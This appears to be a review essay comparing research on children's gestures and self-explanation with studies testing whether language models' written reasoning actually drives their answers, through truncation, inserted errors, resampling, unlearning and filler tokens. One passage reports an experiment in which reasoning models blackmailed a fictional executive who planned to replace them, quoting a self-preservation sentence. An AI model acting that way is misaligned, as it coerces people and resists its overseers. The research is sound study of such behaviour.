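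Activations also differ from a child's gestures because they are part of the process that produces the text. Gesture and speech are both behavior, and either can convey an idea to someone watching. If we find an answer in the activations before it appears in the text, we may only have looked at an earlier stage of the same process.

The mismatches also differ in content. The boy who said he had added three numbers but pointed at four was expressing two different ideas. When a probe detects a model's final answer before the model writes it, there may be only one answer. The closest parallel to the children is a model that gives a wrong answer while its activations indicate the right one.

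If that parallel holds, a model should learn such questions fastest from further training. None of these studies tests that prediction. Villuri and colleagues found that four worked examples in the prompt raised Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy to 81.4%, but the examples mainly shifted its threshold for answering yes across all the questions. They did not train the model, and they leave open how training would affect that threshold. Li and colleagues found different kinds of mismatch in a 32B model that had undergone DeepSeek's reasoning training and in one that had not. This comparison concerns the effect of training on mismatches, not the reverse.

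A direct test could start with questions that a model gets wrong, and use a probe trained on other questions to find those where the model's activations favour the right answer. The researchers would then train the model on all the questions it got wrong and compare how quickly it learned each one. They would have to match the questions by the probability the model already gave to the right answer, because a question it was close to getting right would need less training anyway. Without this matching, they would repeat the mistake that Brainerd found in the research on children.

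## Does making people gesture or explain improve their thinking?

People who gesture or explain a lot may do well because they already know more. In *Self-Explanations*, Chi, Bassok and colleagues (1989) recorded eight students talking aloud as they studied worked examples in physics. The four who did best on later problems solved 82% of them, and the other four solved 46%. The successful students explained far more of the examples to themselves, working out why each step followed and when it would apply. They also spent longer studying. Explaining may have taught them physics, but students who already understand an example also have more to say about it.

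Researchers can separate these possibilities by deciding, usually at random, who gestures or explains. Gesturing or explaining might change the answer a person is working on now, or it might change how much the person learns and so how well they do later. Most of the experiments on people measure later learning, so even a large benefit would not settle whether a model's written reasoning drives the answer it is giving now.

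### Explaining with still hands

In *Explaining Math* (Goldin-Meadow, Nusbaum and colleagues, 2001), children solved equations such as 4 + 5 + 3 = _ + 3 at a blackboard, and adults factored quadratic expressions. After each problem, the experimenter gave them a short list of words or letters to remember. They explained how they had solved the problem, then recalled the list. On half of the problems they could move their hands, and on the other half they had to keep them on the table. The analysis covers the 26 children and 32 adults who gestured when they could.

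Both children and adults remembered reliably more of the list when their hands were free. The researchers conclude that gesturing makes explaining take less effort, which leaves more capacity for remembering the list. Children who could not solve the equations benefited as much as those who could. Shorter explanations don't account for the result, because the children took slightly longer to explain when they gestured (12.9 seconds against 11.1), which should have given them more time to forget.

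Gesturing helped the children with a second task that competed with explaining for mental capacity, but it did not improve their explanations. They explained correctly 64% of the time with their hands free and 67% with their hands still, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Gesturing could not have improved the answers, because they were already on the blackboard.

Keeping one's hands still might also take effort, so the instruction not to gesture could have harmed memory even if gesturing doesn't help it. To check this, the researchers looked at nine children and ten adults who sometimes chose not to gesture when they could have. On the longer lists, these people remembered less when they did not gesture, whether by choice or by instruction. This suggests that gesturing itself helps, but the groups are small, and people may stop gesturing when they are tired or distracted, which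 would also affect their memory. Cook, Yip and Goldin-Meadow (2012) provide better evidence in *Gestures, but not meaningless movements, lighten working memory load when explaining math*. They found that meaningless hand movements did not have the same benefit.

### Do gestures help people find words?

If gesturing makes explaining easier, we might expect people to speak less fluently when they can't gesture. Many psychologists believed this, partly because of a 1996 experiment by Rauscher, Krauss and Chen. The three researchers proposed that a gesture such as an upward movement helps a speaker find spatial words such as "up".

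Kısa, Goldin-Meadow and Casasanto (2021), in *Do Gestures Really Facilitate Speech Production?*, tested whether gesturing helps people speak by having 56 students retell short stories to a partner. Some stories described real movement, such as a rocket going higher, and others used space as a metaphor, as in "my grades went higher". One group had to hold down a key with each hand while they spoke, supposedly to keep the microphones on, while the other group's hands were free.

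The researchers counted pauses, repetitions and corrections in 7,969 phrases, split almost equally between a group that could not gesture and a group that could. The first group produced 1,034 of these disfluencies and the second produced 1,041. The two groups also spoke at nearly the same speed, 213 and 211 words a minute. Preventing gestures made no reliable difference to spatial phrases either. The phrases came from only 56 people, each in one group, so the study could have missed a small effect, but a large one is unlikely.

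Kısa and colleagues then re-examined the earlier evidence. In the 1996 experiment, the main comparison of disfluencies in spatial speech had narrowly missed statistical significance. None of seven other studies that prevented people from gesturing had found more disfluencies, though two had found slower speech.

Kısa and colleagues' case is weaker for single words that people struggle to recall. In two of three experiments, people who could not gesture found fewer words to fit a definition or a picture. Kısa and colleagues discount one of these partly because people found only 21% of the words when they gestured, compared with 53% when they did not. But people may gesture because they are stuck, so this correlation is weak evidence about whether gesturing helps them. The drop in recall when gesture was prevented is better evidence of a cause. It is still unclear whether the meaning of the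 gestures mattered. In the other of these two experiments, on children, those who found the word had also made more meaningless movements, such as self-touch, so the children may just have been more at ease with their hands free.

Kısa and colleagues still accept that gesturing helps memory and learning. Goldin-Meadow co-authored both the 2001 and the 2021 experiments. The results are compatible because a person who keeps their hands still can speak just as fluently but have less capacity left for remembering a list.

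### Telling children to gesture

In *Making children gesture brings out implicit knowledge and leads to learning* (2007), Broaders, Cook and colleagues told some children to move their hands while explaining their answers to unfamiliar math problems and told others to keep still. The children who had to gesture expressed strategies with their hands that they had not expressed before, including correct ones, but they still got the problems wrong. After a lesson, they solved more problems than the children who had kept still. The average difference was 1.5 problems according to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, though summaries of the experiment give different figures.

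This is the clearest case in which the two effects differ. Gesturing did not improve the children's answers at the time, but it seems to have helped them learn more from what came next. The comparison group had to keep still, so some of the difference may again come from the effort of not moving.

Gesturing may sometimes change what a person says while they are gesturing. Seccia and Goldin-Meadow describe an experiment in which children explained whether stealing is worse than cheating. Children who had to gesture considered other people's perspectives more in their spoken explanations than children who were not allowed to gesture. Moral questions like this have no single correct answer, so the result shows that the children's stated reasoning changed, not that they reached better conclusions.

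Neither of these experiments specified what the gestures should convey. Goldin-Meadow, Cook and Mitchell (2009), in *Gesturing gives children new ideas about math*, controlled this by teaching 128 fourth-grade children exactly what to do. None of them could solve equations like 3 + 2 + 8 = _ + 8 beforehand. All of them learned to say "I want to make one side equal to the other side", and the researchers randomly divided them into three groups:

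- One group learned only the words.
- Another also learned to make a V with two fingers under the 3 and the 2, the numbers that add up to the answer, and then point at the blank.
- The third learned the same movement, but with the V under the 2 and the 8, which do not add up to the answer.

The experimenter never explained the movements. All the children then had the same lesson, and before and after each problem they tried, they repeated the words and any gestures they had learned earlier. On the test afterwards, the group with the correct gesture did best, followed by the group with the partly correct gesture and then the group with only the words. Even the partly correct gesture helped more than words alone, so gesturing can't have helped only by directing children's eyes to the right numbers.

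The researchers argue that the children learned by gesturing. Those who solved more problems also tended to mention adding two of the numbers in their spoken explanations after the lesson, although the experimenter had never stated this idea in words. Goldin-Meadow concluded in Medical Xpress' *Gestures lend a hand in learning mathematics* (2009) that the idea "must have come from their own gestures".

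The experiment supports the claim that the taught movements caused the extra learning, because children were randomly assigned to learn them. It gives weaker evidence about how the movements helped. The researchers did not control which children put the idea into words. A child who learned to solve the equations in some other way could also describe the strategy, so the words might be a result of the learning rather than a step towards it. The groups also received different information, because the correct gesture showed which numbers to add and no group heard this in speech. A spoken hint might have worked equally well.

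A 2008 experiment by Cook, Mitchell and Goldin-Meadow avoids this second problem. They taught 84 children the idea of making both sides of an equation equal, in words, in gestures or in both, so every group had the same strategy. In this experiment, gesturing mainly helped children retain what they had learned. According to Seccia and Goldin-Meadow, the children who had only the words learned to solve the equations but did not retain this four weeks later, whereas those who had gestured did. Sherwood describes the same difference in *Important Gestures in Learning*, with only a third of the speech group remembering.

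### Which children benefit?

Later experiments tested whether gesturing is better than other ways of using the hands. In *The effects of gesture and action training on the retention of math*, Kersey, Carrazza and colleagues (2024) taught 142 children who had failed every equation on a first test. In the first of two experiments, half learned the V-shaped gesture and half picked up magnetic number tiles and held them over the blank. In the second, every child did both, but the order varied. The table shows the share of problems they solved.

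| Training | Straight after | Next day | Four weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gesture only | 53% | 54% | 63% |
| Tiles only | 47% | 49% | 42% |
| Tiles, then gesture | 49% | 52% | 57% |
| Gesture, then tiles | 54% | 52% | 48% |

The children who gestured kept improving after the lesson, while those who moved tiles did not. Kersey and colleagues suggest that gesturing leads to deeper learning because it is more abstract and harder at first. Since every group moved their hands, the experiments don't show that either movement is better than words alone.

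In the second experiment, children who had produced no gesture-speech mismatches beforehand did better if they started with the tiles, but the order made no reliable difference to the others. Kersey and colleagues think that less prepared children need something concrete first, but that conclusion rests on 24 children and a barely significant result (p = 0.047). A simpler explanation is that what children practised last may matter more than moving from concrete to abstract, since the table shows that those whose training ended with gesture improved over the four weeks in both experiments. Mismatches did not predict how much children learned overall in either experiment.

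In *Learners’ Spontaneous Gesture Before a Math Lesson Predicts the Efficacy of Seeing*, Congdon, Wakefield and colleagues (2024) found that children who already gestured when they explained their answers retained more from making gestures, or watching a teacher make them, than from handling objects. Gesture also helped these children more than objects did with new kinds of problem. Children who had not gestured beforehand initially learned less, and later retained less, from making gestures than from handling objects. Mangelsdorf found that teaching children to gesture particularly helped those who were anxious about math.

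Teachers therefore can't assume that making a child gesture will help. We also don't know what distinguishes the children who benefit. The researchers could not assign anxiety or a habit of gesturing as they assigned the lessons, and children who gesture without prompting may differ from others in many ways.

### Asking people to explain

Chi and colleagues followed their study of physics students with an experiment. In *Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves Understanding* (1994), they asked 14 eighth graders to explain to themselves each sentence of a text about the circulatory system. Ten others read the text twice. On a test given before and after the reading, the students who explained improved by 32 percentage points and the others by 22.

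Students who gave many explanations understood the circulatory system better than those who gave few. This comparison has the same weakness as the one between the physics students, because the researchers chose who was asked to explain but not how much they explained.

Many researchers have since repeated the basic comparison. *Inducing Self-Explanation* (Bisra, Liu and colleagues, 2018) combined 69 results from 64 reports and found that prompts to explain raised learning by an average of 0.55 standard deviations. If scores follow a normal distribution, the average learner with prompts would do better than about 71% of learners without them.

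Some of the benefit may come from extra time, though. Explaining a sentence usually takes longer than rereading it, and more time with the material helps by itself. Bisra and colleagues coded 20 features of the studies, including how long the treatment lasted, to see which went with larger benefits. These comparisons can't fully isolate the effect of time, because studies with longer treatments also differ in other ways. The direct test is to give the comparison group an equally long and useful task.

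*Is self-explanation worth the time?* (McEldoon, Durkin and Rittle-Johnson, 2013) studied 69 children in second to fourth grade solving equations of the same kind as in the gesture experiments. One group explained solutions, a second solved the same number of problems without explaining, and a third solved extra problems in the time the first group spent explaining. The children who explained learned more than the second group, but their advantage over the third was modest and appeared on only some parts of the tests. Any good use of the same time may therefore give much of the usual benefit of explaining. I would treat 0.55 as an estimate of what happens when a teacher adds prompts to a lesson, and expect the effect of explaining itself to be smaller.

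The effect also depends on what people explain. *Eliciting explanations* (Rittle-Johnson and Loehr, 2017) reviewed studies in which prompts to explain had failed or had helped with one thing at the expense of another. Prompts work best where general principles govern the material, because explaining draws attention to principles and away from details. Explaining correct material tends to help, but explaining one's own answers does not reliably improve learning, because those answers may be wrong.

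Nearly all of these effects are on later tests. For effects on the task at hand, the best human evidence is still the pooled result by Fox and colleagues that people who have to explain their thoughts during a task perform better on it than people who work silently.

### When explaining leads people astray

Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder (2013), in *The hazards of explanation*, predicted that if explaining makes people look for broad patterns, it should make learning worse when a pattern has exceptions. One experiment used the vehicle task that Liu and colleagues later adapted for language models, in which a general rule has a few exceptions. People who had to explain why each vehicle belonged to its category found it harder to learn the exceptions than people who did not. In a second experiment, on categories of people, explaining also led to overgeneralisation.

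We can learn at least as much about causes from this result as from the average benefit. The harm can't easily be due to extra time and effort, which should help people learn exceptions. Explaining seems to change what people look for, and whether that helps depends on the material. So an explanation can affect someone's thinking even if it isn't true. If someone explains a vehicle's category with a rule that has exceptions, the explanation is poor, but searching for the rule still affected what they learned.

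### Explanations in prompts and in training

In 2022, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues tried a similar intervention on language models in *Can language models learn from explanations in context?* Across 40 difficult tasks, they added explanations after the answers to the sample questions in a prompt. The model then had to answer a new question without first explaining it, so nothing it wrote could have helped. The explanations improved the largest model's performance but not that of smaller models. Scrambled explanations and explanations from other questions helped less, which suggests that the connection between a question and its explanation mattered.

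People wrote these explanations, so the human counterpart is a student reading a teacher's explanation, not one explaining something to themselves. The benefit also depended on the model and the task. Wei and colleagues had found that worked steps helped a great deal on school math problems when placed before the answers, but did little when placed after them. Ye and Durrett (2022), in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, found only small to moderate gains from explanations for most of the models they tested. The models' own explanations often contradicted the source text or did not support their answers.

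*STaR*, by Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), is closer to self-explanation. A model with six billion parameters attempted a set of questions, writing its reasoning before each answer. The researchers kept the reasoning that led to correct answers. Where the model failed, they gave it the correct answer as a hint and had it write reasoning that led there. They trained the model on both kinds of text and repeated the process. On a test of everyday knowledge, the trained model answered 72.5% of questions correctly, compared with 60.0% for the same model trained to answer directly.

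The filter deals with the problem that Rittle-Johnson and Loehr describe, because the model never trains on reasoning for an answer known to be wrong. But a correct answer does not guarantee sound reasoning, as Puduppully and colleagues later found with small models trained on shuffled text. When the model received the answer first, it was trained on something very like post-hoc rationalisation.

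STaR's gain also combines the two effects, because the trained model still wrote out its reasoning on the test. The training may have taught it more, the reasoning may have helped it with each answer, or both. Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023) came closer to separating these effects in *Distilling Step-by-Step!* They trained small models on two separate tasks, giving an answer and writing an explanation, using explanations from a much larger model. On the test, the small models gave only the answer but still did better than models trained on answers alone. Explanations can therefore improve what a model learns even if it writes none when answering.

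## What happens to a model's answer when its reasoning is cut or changed?

One way to test whether a model's written steps affect its current answer is to corrupt the steps, as Bao and colleagues did. The table lists seven ways, with the main assumption behind each.

| Intervention | What the researchers do | What they have to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation | Cut the text after a sentence and make the model answer at once | The forced answer shows how far the reasoning had got |
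| Inserted error | Replace a sentence with a wrong version and usually let the model continue | A model that uses the text will follow the error |
| Paraphrase | Reword the text but keep its meaning | The new wording keeps everything that matters |
| Resampling | Have the model rewrite a sentence and everything after it, many times | Some of the new sentences differ in meaning from the old one |
| Blocked attention | Stop later text from drawing directly on a sentence | The block does not disrupt the model in other ways |
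| Replaced activations | Overwrite the activations at the reasoning tokens with those from a run without reasoning | The information is still at those positions in that layer |
| Unlearning | Train the model until it becomes unlikely to write a step, then ask the question again | The training removes the content of that step and little else |

### Early tests on short reasoning

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tried the first three interventions on a 175-billion-parameter model. They gave it eight sets of multiple-choice questions and collected 100 chains of thought for each question, averaging four sentences each.

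To test truncation, they made the model answer with none of the text, then with the text cut off after each sentence, and checked whether each answer matched the one it gave after the full text. The resulting score is 0 if the model gives its final answer from the start, and higher the later it arrives at that answer.

In the test with inserted errors, a second model rewrote one sentence of the first model's reasoning to include a mistake, and the first model continued from there. In one question, 30% of a population owned a television and 24% of those people owned at least four, so the correct answer was 7.2%. When the second model changed the 24% to 20%, the first model worked out 6%, which was not an option, and chose 4.67%. The error changed the answer, but not to the nearest option, since 7.2% was slightly closer to 6%.

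The table shows five of the eight sets.

| Questions | Accuracy, without → with reasoning | Truncation score | Inserted-error score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% → 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% → 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 71% → 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 82% → 84% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% → 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

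Reasoning changed the answer over 60% of the time on AQuA, but less than 10% of the time on OpenBookQA and both sets of ARC questions. On LogiQA, it changed many answers but hardly improved accuracy.

The low scores are harder to interpret. On ARC Easy, the model was right 96% of the time both with and without reasoning, so the two answers could differ on at most about 8% of attempts, which leaves little room to detect an effect of the text. The inserted-error scores may be too high. After each error, the model generated new text for the rest of its reasoning, and some answers would probably have changed even if it had continued from the original sentence. A comparison with such runs would have shown how many.

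In the paraphrasing test, another model reworded the beginning of the reasoning without seeing the question. Accuracy stayed nearly the same, which is evidence against the idea that the wording carries useful information beyond its meaning.

Lanham and colleagues also compared models of different sizes. On seven of the eight sets, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of a 175-billion-parameter model. On addition problems, answers with and without reasoning agreed more often when the model was larger or the sum was easier. The researchers conclude that larger models' reasoning is less faithful. The results more directly show that larger models need the reasoning less, since two correct answers will agree however the model reached them. Bao and colleagues also found that size alone did not make answers depend more on the written steps. Adding worked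 examples to the prompt increased that dependence, and further training on human feedback reduced it.

### The sentence that settles the answer

Reasoning models write much longer texts, which lets researchers look for the point at which the answer settles. Scalena and colleagues did this in June 2026 with gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 26B, on two sets of math problems, one of logic puzzles and one of graduate-level science questions. For a chain of thought with n sentences, they built a series of inputs, where i runs from 0 to n:

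Xᵢ = question + first i sentences + end of reasoning + "Therefore, the final answer is"

The step confidence, pᵢ, is the probability the model then gives to the first token of an answer. From this they calculated:

Gain from sentence i: Δᵢ = pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁

Commitment boundary: i* = the sentence with the largest Δᵢ

Threshold: τ = p₀ + ½(pₙ − p₀)

In an invented example, a model's confidence is 0.10 without reasoning, then 0.15, 0.20, 0.85 and 0.90 after each of four sentences. The threshold is 0.50. The third sentence raises confidence by 0.65, so it is the boundary. If confidence is at or below the threshold, the researchers count the model as having no guess. If confidence is above the threshold, they compare the model's answer at that point with its final answer and count it as an intermediate guess if the two differ.

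The paper defines pᵢ inconsistently. In the main text it is confidence in whichever answer is most likely at that point, but in an appendix it is confidence in the final answer. Under the first definition, the largest jump could be towards an intermediate guess that the model later drops.

One sentence usually produced most of the gain. In gpt-oss-20b, the largest gain from a sentence was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Gemma 4 26B often reached its final answer after 13–23% of its reasoning tokens, and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%. The point at which the answer appeared depended more on the model than on the type of problem.

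The text before the boundary often included real changes of answer. On one of the math sets, gpt-oss-20b's reasoning was more than twice as long when it included a confident intermediate guess (688 tokens, compared with 306 without one), and separate attempts at the same problem tended to produce the same guesses. After the boundary, the models wrote words such as "wait" and "but" about as often as before, although their answers had stopped changing.

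These results describe only cases in which reasoning helped. The researchers dropped every text for which the model was already right without reasoning, or for which its confidence in the correct answer rose by less than 0.5. This filter does not guarantee that the rise will come in a single jump. They also dropped texts in which two different answers began with the same token, including more than half of Gemma's texts on AIME 2025, the harder math set.

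Truncation shows that the text up to the boundary is enough to produce the answer. Scalena and colleagues also tested how much the numbers before and after the boundary matter by changing a random share of them by 1 to 5. They ran this test only with gpt-oss-20b on AIME 2025.

| Numbers changed | Answer survived, damage before the boundary | Answer survived, damage after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
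| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The comparison is biased toward their conclusion because the two conditions kept different amounts of text. When the damage came before the boundary, the model received only the damaged part. When it came after, the model received the whole text, including an intact first part that was already enough for the answer. A fairer test would keep the full text in both conditions.

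The later text also affected the answers, although the researchers call it "epiphenomenal". When they changed half of its numbers, 28% of the answers changed, even though the model could still read the undamaged earlier reasoning. Errors after the boundary can therefore mislead the model, even if correct text there adds little.

A more practical test is to stop the model once its answer has settled. Scalena and colleagues trained a probe to detect this point from the model's activations. On a standard set of math problems, stopping gpt-oss-20b at the first detection cut reasoning tokens by 39% and kept 89% of the accuracy it had with full reasoning. Waiting for five detections in a row cut tokens by 26% and kept 98%. Some of the drop in accuracy came from stopping too early, so the drop does not measure how often the later text was useful.

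All of these results concern the answer a model gives when forced to stop reasoning. The closing phrase pushes the model to commit to an answer, and without it the model might have kept considering alternatives. Scalena and colleagues acknowledge this and add that the later text might help in ways they did not measure, such as in answering a user's next question.

Influential sentences may also be more scattered than a single boundary suggests. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) scores how much each step affects the final answer, and finds influential steps mixed in with what it calls decorative ones. In Kimi-K2.6, a very large model, over 30% of the steps on math problems had almost no effect. Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps largely preserved performance. This helps check the individual scores, because two sentences that repeat each other could each seem unnecessary when only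 one is missing.

### Sentences that change the direction

Forcing a model to answer right after a sentence understates the sentence's effect if its benefit comes later. For example, a model that has written a good plan but not yet carried it out will answer poorly. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) therefore let the model finish its reasoning. They went back to the start of each sentence, had the model continue 100 times from there, and compared the final answers with those from 100 runs that kept the sentence.

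They used ten difficult math problems that a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, with one correct and one incorrect chain of thought for each. If Sᵢ is the original sentence and Tᵢ its replacement, the importance of the sentence is:

Importance(Sᵢ) = D[answers when Tᵢ differs in meaning from Sᵢ ‖ answers when Sᵢ stays]

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they differ more. The condition on meaning matters because the model often restates the same thing in slightly different words.

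In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasoned that each of the five digits takes four binary digits, which gives 20. But the first 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three, so the correct answer is 19. In sentence 13, the model switched to converting the number to decimal. Runs that kept this sentence were much more likely to end in the right answer. Forcing the model to answer at that point did not reveal the sentence's importance, because the model had not yet done the calculation.

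The two measures also ranked types of sentence differently. With forced answers, calculations had the largest effect. With resampling, plans and expressions of doubt, including decisions to go back, mattered more than calculations or recalled facts. Once a model has a plan, it will usually do the same calculation again if someone removes it. A low resampling score may therefore mean only that the earlier text made the calculation almost inevitable, not that the model could have done without it.

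Bogdan and colleagues also blocked attention, the mechanism by which a Transformer uses earlier tokens. They stopped all later tokens from attending to one sentence and measured how much the model's predictions for each later sentence changed. This aims to isolate the sentence's direct effect, whereas resampling also includes effects through the text written in between. The two methods' results correlated only modestly, averaging 0.20 overall and 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Some disagreement is expected because the methods measure different effects, but the researchers acknowledge that blocking attention also creates conditions that did not occur in the model's training.

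### Text the model would not have written

Resampling may not remove an idea for good, because the model can bring it back a few sentences later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) kept resampling until the idea no longer reappeared, and called the number of attempts the idea's resilience. They measured importance using only runs in which the idea never returned.

They applied this to a fictional scenario in which a model handles a company's email and learns from it that an executive plans to replace the model and is having an affair. Four reasoning models sometimes blackmailed the executive. Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", disappeared after about one to four attempts to remove them and had almost no effect on the decision. Sentences containing plans for the blackmail had more effect.

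The low score for self-preservation sentences is more informative than the result for planning sentences, because it was harder to predict. We would expect planning sentences to score highly on this measure, since a run in which the model never again writes anything like a plan for blackmail very likely won't include blackmail. Macar and colleagues suggest that the self-preservation sentences were rationalisations, but they warn that the measure can't rule out a motive the model did not write down.

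They also inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concern and similar thoughts into the model's reasoning. Some were handwritten, and some came from another model or from the same model in a different context. Others were sentences the model itself produced when resampled at that point. The resampled sentences sometimes eliminated blackmail, while the others had little effect on its rate. An inserted sentence may therefore have a weak effect only because it does not fit the surrounding reasoning.

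The resampled sentences were also more specific than the handwritten ones, which may be why they worked better. A handwritten sentence might read "Actually, I'm not sure about this", while a resampled one read "However, that's speculative" in reply to a particular idea.

The advantage also did not fully extend to math problems. On these, the model ignored 32.3% of resampled sentences, compared with 9.2% of handwritten ones. Macar and colleagues suggest that corrections in mathematics depend less on context.

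Their experiments also show that a sentence can strongly predict a model's answer without having much influence on it. When a model screened job applications, almost every reasoning text containing "Therefore, the answer is no" ended in a rejection. But the sentence itself had very little effect, because the earlier reasoning had already determined the decision.

### Training a model to forget a step

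Removing a sentence from the text does not remove the knowledge behind it. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, therefore changed the model itself. They took one sentence from its reasoning and trained the model to make the content words in it less likely, while trying to preserve its predictions for steps from other questions. They then asked the original question again, without letting the model write any reasoning. The effect of step i is:

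Effectᵢ = p(original answer, original model) − p(original answer, model after unlearning step i)

Researchers counted a chain of thought as faithful if making the model unlearn any one of its steps changed the answer. Across four small models and four sets of questions, this happened for 22% to 71% of the chains. In 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, unlearning changed the answer more often than inserting an error did.

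The training was fairly precise. Afterwards, the models gave the same answers to 95–99% of other questions from the same set, and their scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed. But small accidental effects could add up, because a text has about five steps and counts as faithful if unlearning any one of them changes the answer. For Llama 3 8B on one of the science sets, unlearning a step changed 1.7% of answers to other questions. If it accidentally changed the answer to the question being tested at the same rate, five independent steps would produce at least one change about 8% of the time (1 − 0.983⁵). Since 40% of this model's texts counted as faithful, accidents probably explain only a small part of the result.

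The larger problem is that the test cannot show whether written reasoning drives answers, because the models gave both answers without writing any. A change in the answer shows that the model was using the knowledge the step describes, which is evidence only that the text is accurate.

For the same reason, as Zaman and Srivastava note, the method applies only to questions on which a model gives the same answer with and without reasoning. This excludes cases where the written reasoning changed the answer.

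An unchanged answer is also hard to interpret. The training may have failed to remove the knowledge, the model may have had another way to reach the answer, or the written reasoning may really have been an inaccurate account of how the model reached it. Tutek and colleagues therefore treat their percentages as a lower bound on faithfulness.

### Replacing the activations

Another approach is to leave the words in place and remove some of the information the model has computed from them. In *Bypassing the Rationale*, Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026) ran models on the same question with and without reasoning. They then replaced the activations at the reasoning tokens, one layer at a time, with activations from the run without reasoning, and measured how much less likely a given answer became.

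Overwriting any activations can damage a model, so they made the same change at an equal number of randomly chosen positions outside the reasoning. If R is the loss from overwriting the reasoning positions and C the average loss from the random ones, both measured as a fall in the logarithm of the answer's probability, the CoT Mediation Index is:

CMI = max(0, R − C) / (R + C)

If R were 0.6 and C were 0.2, the index would be 0.5. An index of 0 means that overwriting the reasoning did no more harm than overwriting other text. The researchers also set the index to 0 when both losses are tiny, and they use a minimum value for the denominator to keep small losses from inflating the index.

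On yes-or-no questions, the average index across layers ranged from 0 for Qwen3-4B to 0.123 for a Phi model that sends tokens through different specialised parts. It was 0.082 for Phi-4-mini-reasoning and 0.0065 for Phi-4, a model nearly four times the size. This suggests that training a model to reason matters more than its size, although the comparison involves only two models.

The index can be low even when the reasoning influenced the answer. An early layer may copy information from the reasoning to other positions, so overwriting the reasoning positions in a later layer would have no effect. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues make this point themselves. For the same reason, an average over all layers can hide a strong effect in a few of them.

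A more serious problem is that none of the main tests used reasoning that the model had written for the question. For the yes-or-no questions, the "reasoning" in the prompt included facts and sub-questions from the dataset. For a set of questions about common misconceptions, it was only the phrase "Let's think step by step". The index was close to 0 on almost all of these, but the models had no reasoning to use. The math problems came with worked solutions stored in a file, and the index for one old chat model ranged from 0 to 0.868. Each test covered only 10 to 20 questions by default. The matched control is a good idea, but the results are weak evidence about whether models use their own reasoning.

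### What an unchanged answer leaves open

*Fragile Thoughts* (2026) gives a model a score near 1 if it still answers correctly after someone damages its reasoning, and calls this robustness. Under the earlier approach of Lanham and colleagues, the same result would suggest that the reasoning was post-hoc. Both interpretations are possible, because a model can keep its answer either by ignoring the text or by repairing it.

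In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) changed models' reasoning in seven ways on math, science and logic problems. The models usually recovered, though less well when the change came early. Expressions of doubt seemed to help them recover, and irrelevant or misleading insertions could make the reasoning more than three times as long. If a model reaches the right answer only after writing this extra text, the unchanged answer is evidence that its reasoning matters.

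Paraphrasing lowered accuracy here, although it had seemed harmless in the early tests. It removed many expressions of doubt, and the models then wrote less. The four-sentence texts in the 2023 tests probably contained little checking that a paraphrase could remove. A paraphrase can therefore remove something the model uses even if it keeps every fact and calculation.

Models can also repair an error without writing the correction. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) separates recoveries that the written reasoning supports from those it does not, and finds evidence that the two kinds depend on different mechanisms. The model that wrote 16 for a hypotenuse and then used 13 made the second kind. The wrong figure did not affect its answer, but a correct figure in the same place might have.

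A model may work out the answer again even when there is no error to repair. If we delete "3 + 6 = 9" from the cafeteria problem, the model can still add the 3 and the 6. If it does, the deleted line wasn't necessary, but the model may still have used it in the original run by reading the 9 from the text instead of calculating it.

A changed answer is better evidence that text can influence a model, but it still doesn't show that the model needed the original sentence. Tutek and colleagues point out that an inserted mistake may override a calculation the model had already done correctly in its activations.

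## Do the words help, or only the extra computation?

When researchers cut part of a model's written reasoning, they remove computation as well as words, because the model does some computation at every token. If accuracy then falls, the cause may be the loss of the text's content or only the loss of computation.

Researchers can separate these explanations by keeping the number of tokens fixed and changing the content. They might replace 200 tokens of reasoning with 200 dots, or with steps from a different problem. If the model does equally well, its answers didn't depend on the meaning of the original reasoning. Studies of self-explanation use the same logic when they give the comparison group an equally long task.

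The simplest replacement is filler, such as a row of dots or a count from 1 to 100. Filler is the same for every question, so its tokens contain no information about any particular question.

### Dots in place of reasoning

In early tests, filler did not help Claude 2 or GPT-3.5. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, tested whether a Transformer could learn to use it. They trained a very small model, with 34 million parameters, to say whether a list contained three numbers whose digits add up to a multiple of 10 in each position. For example, 75, 22 and 13 qualify because 7 + 2 + 1 and 5 + 2 + 3 both equal 10.

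On lists of 12 items, the model was right 100% of the time with dots before the answer. Without dots it reached 66%, close to guessing, even after five times as many training steps. In an easier task, the model had to count pairs that cancelled in a list of disguised digits, and the list showed how they were disguised only at the end. The model scored 78.7% with nothing before the answer, 93.6% with filler and 95.1% with written steps.

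The models needed special training to use the dots. Half of the training examples contained dots, and the other half contained the written steps of a method that splits into independent parts, such as adding up every pair of numbers. A model can add 75 and 22 at one dot and 75 and 13 at another, because neither sum depends on the other. When Pfau and colleagues trained models on dots alone, the dots gave no benefit. Models trained on written steps that built on earlier results also failed to learn to use the dots in eight of nine runs.

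Dots can therefore fully replace written reasoning on some problems if the model is trained to use them. We can't infer much from this about ordinary reasoning text, in which one step often depends on the result of the previous one.

### Stronger models and filler

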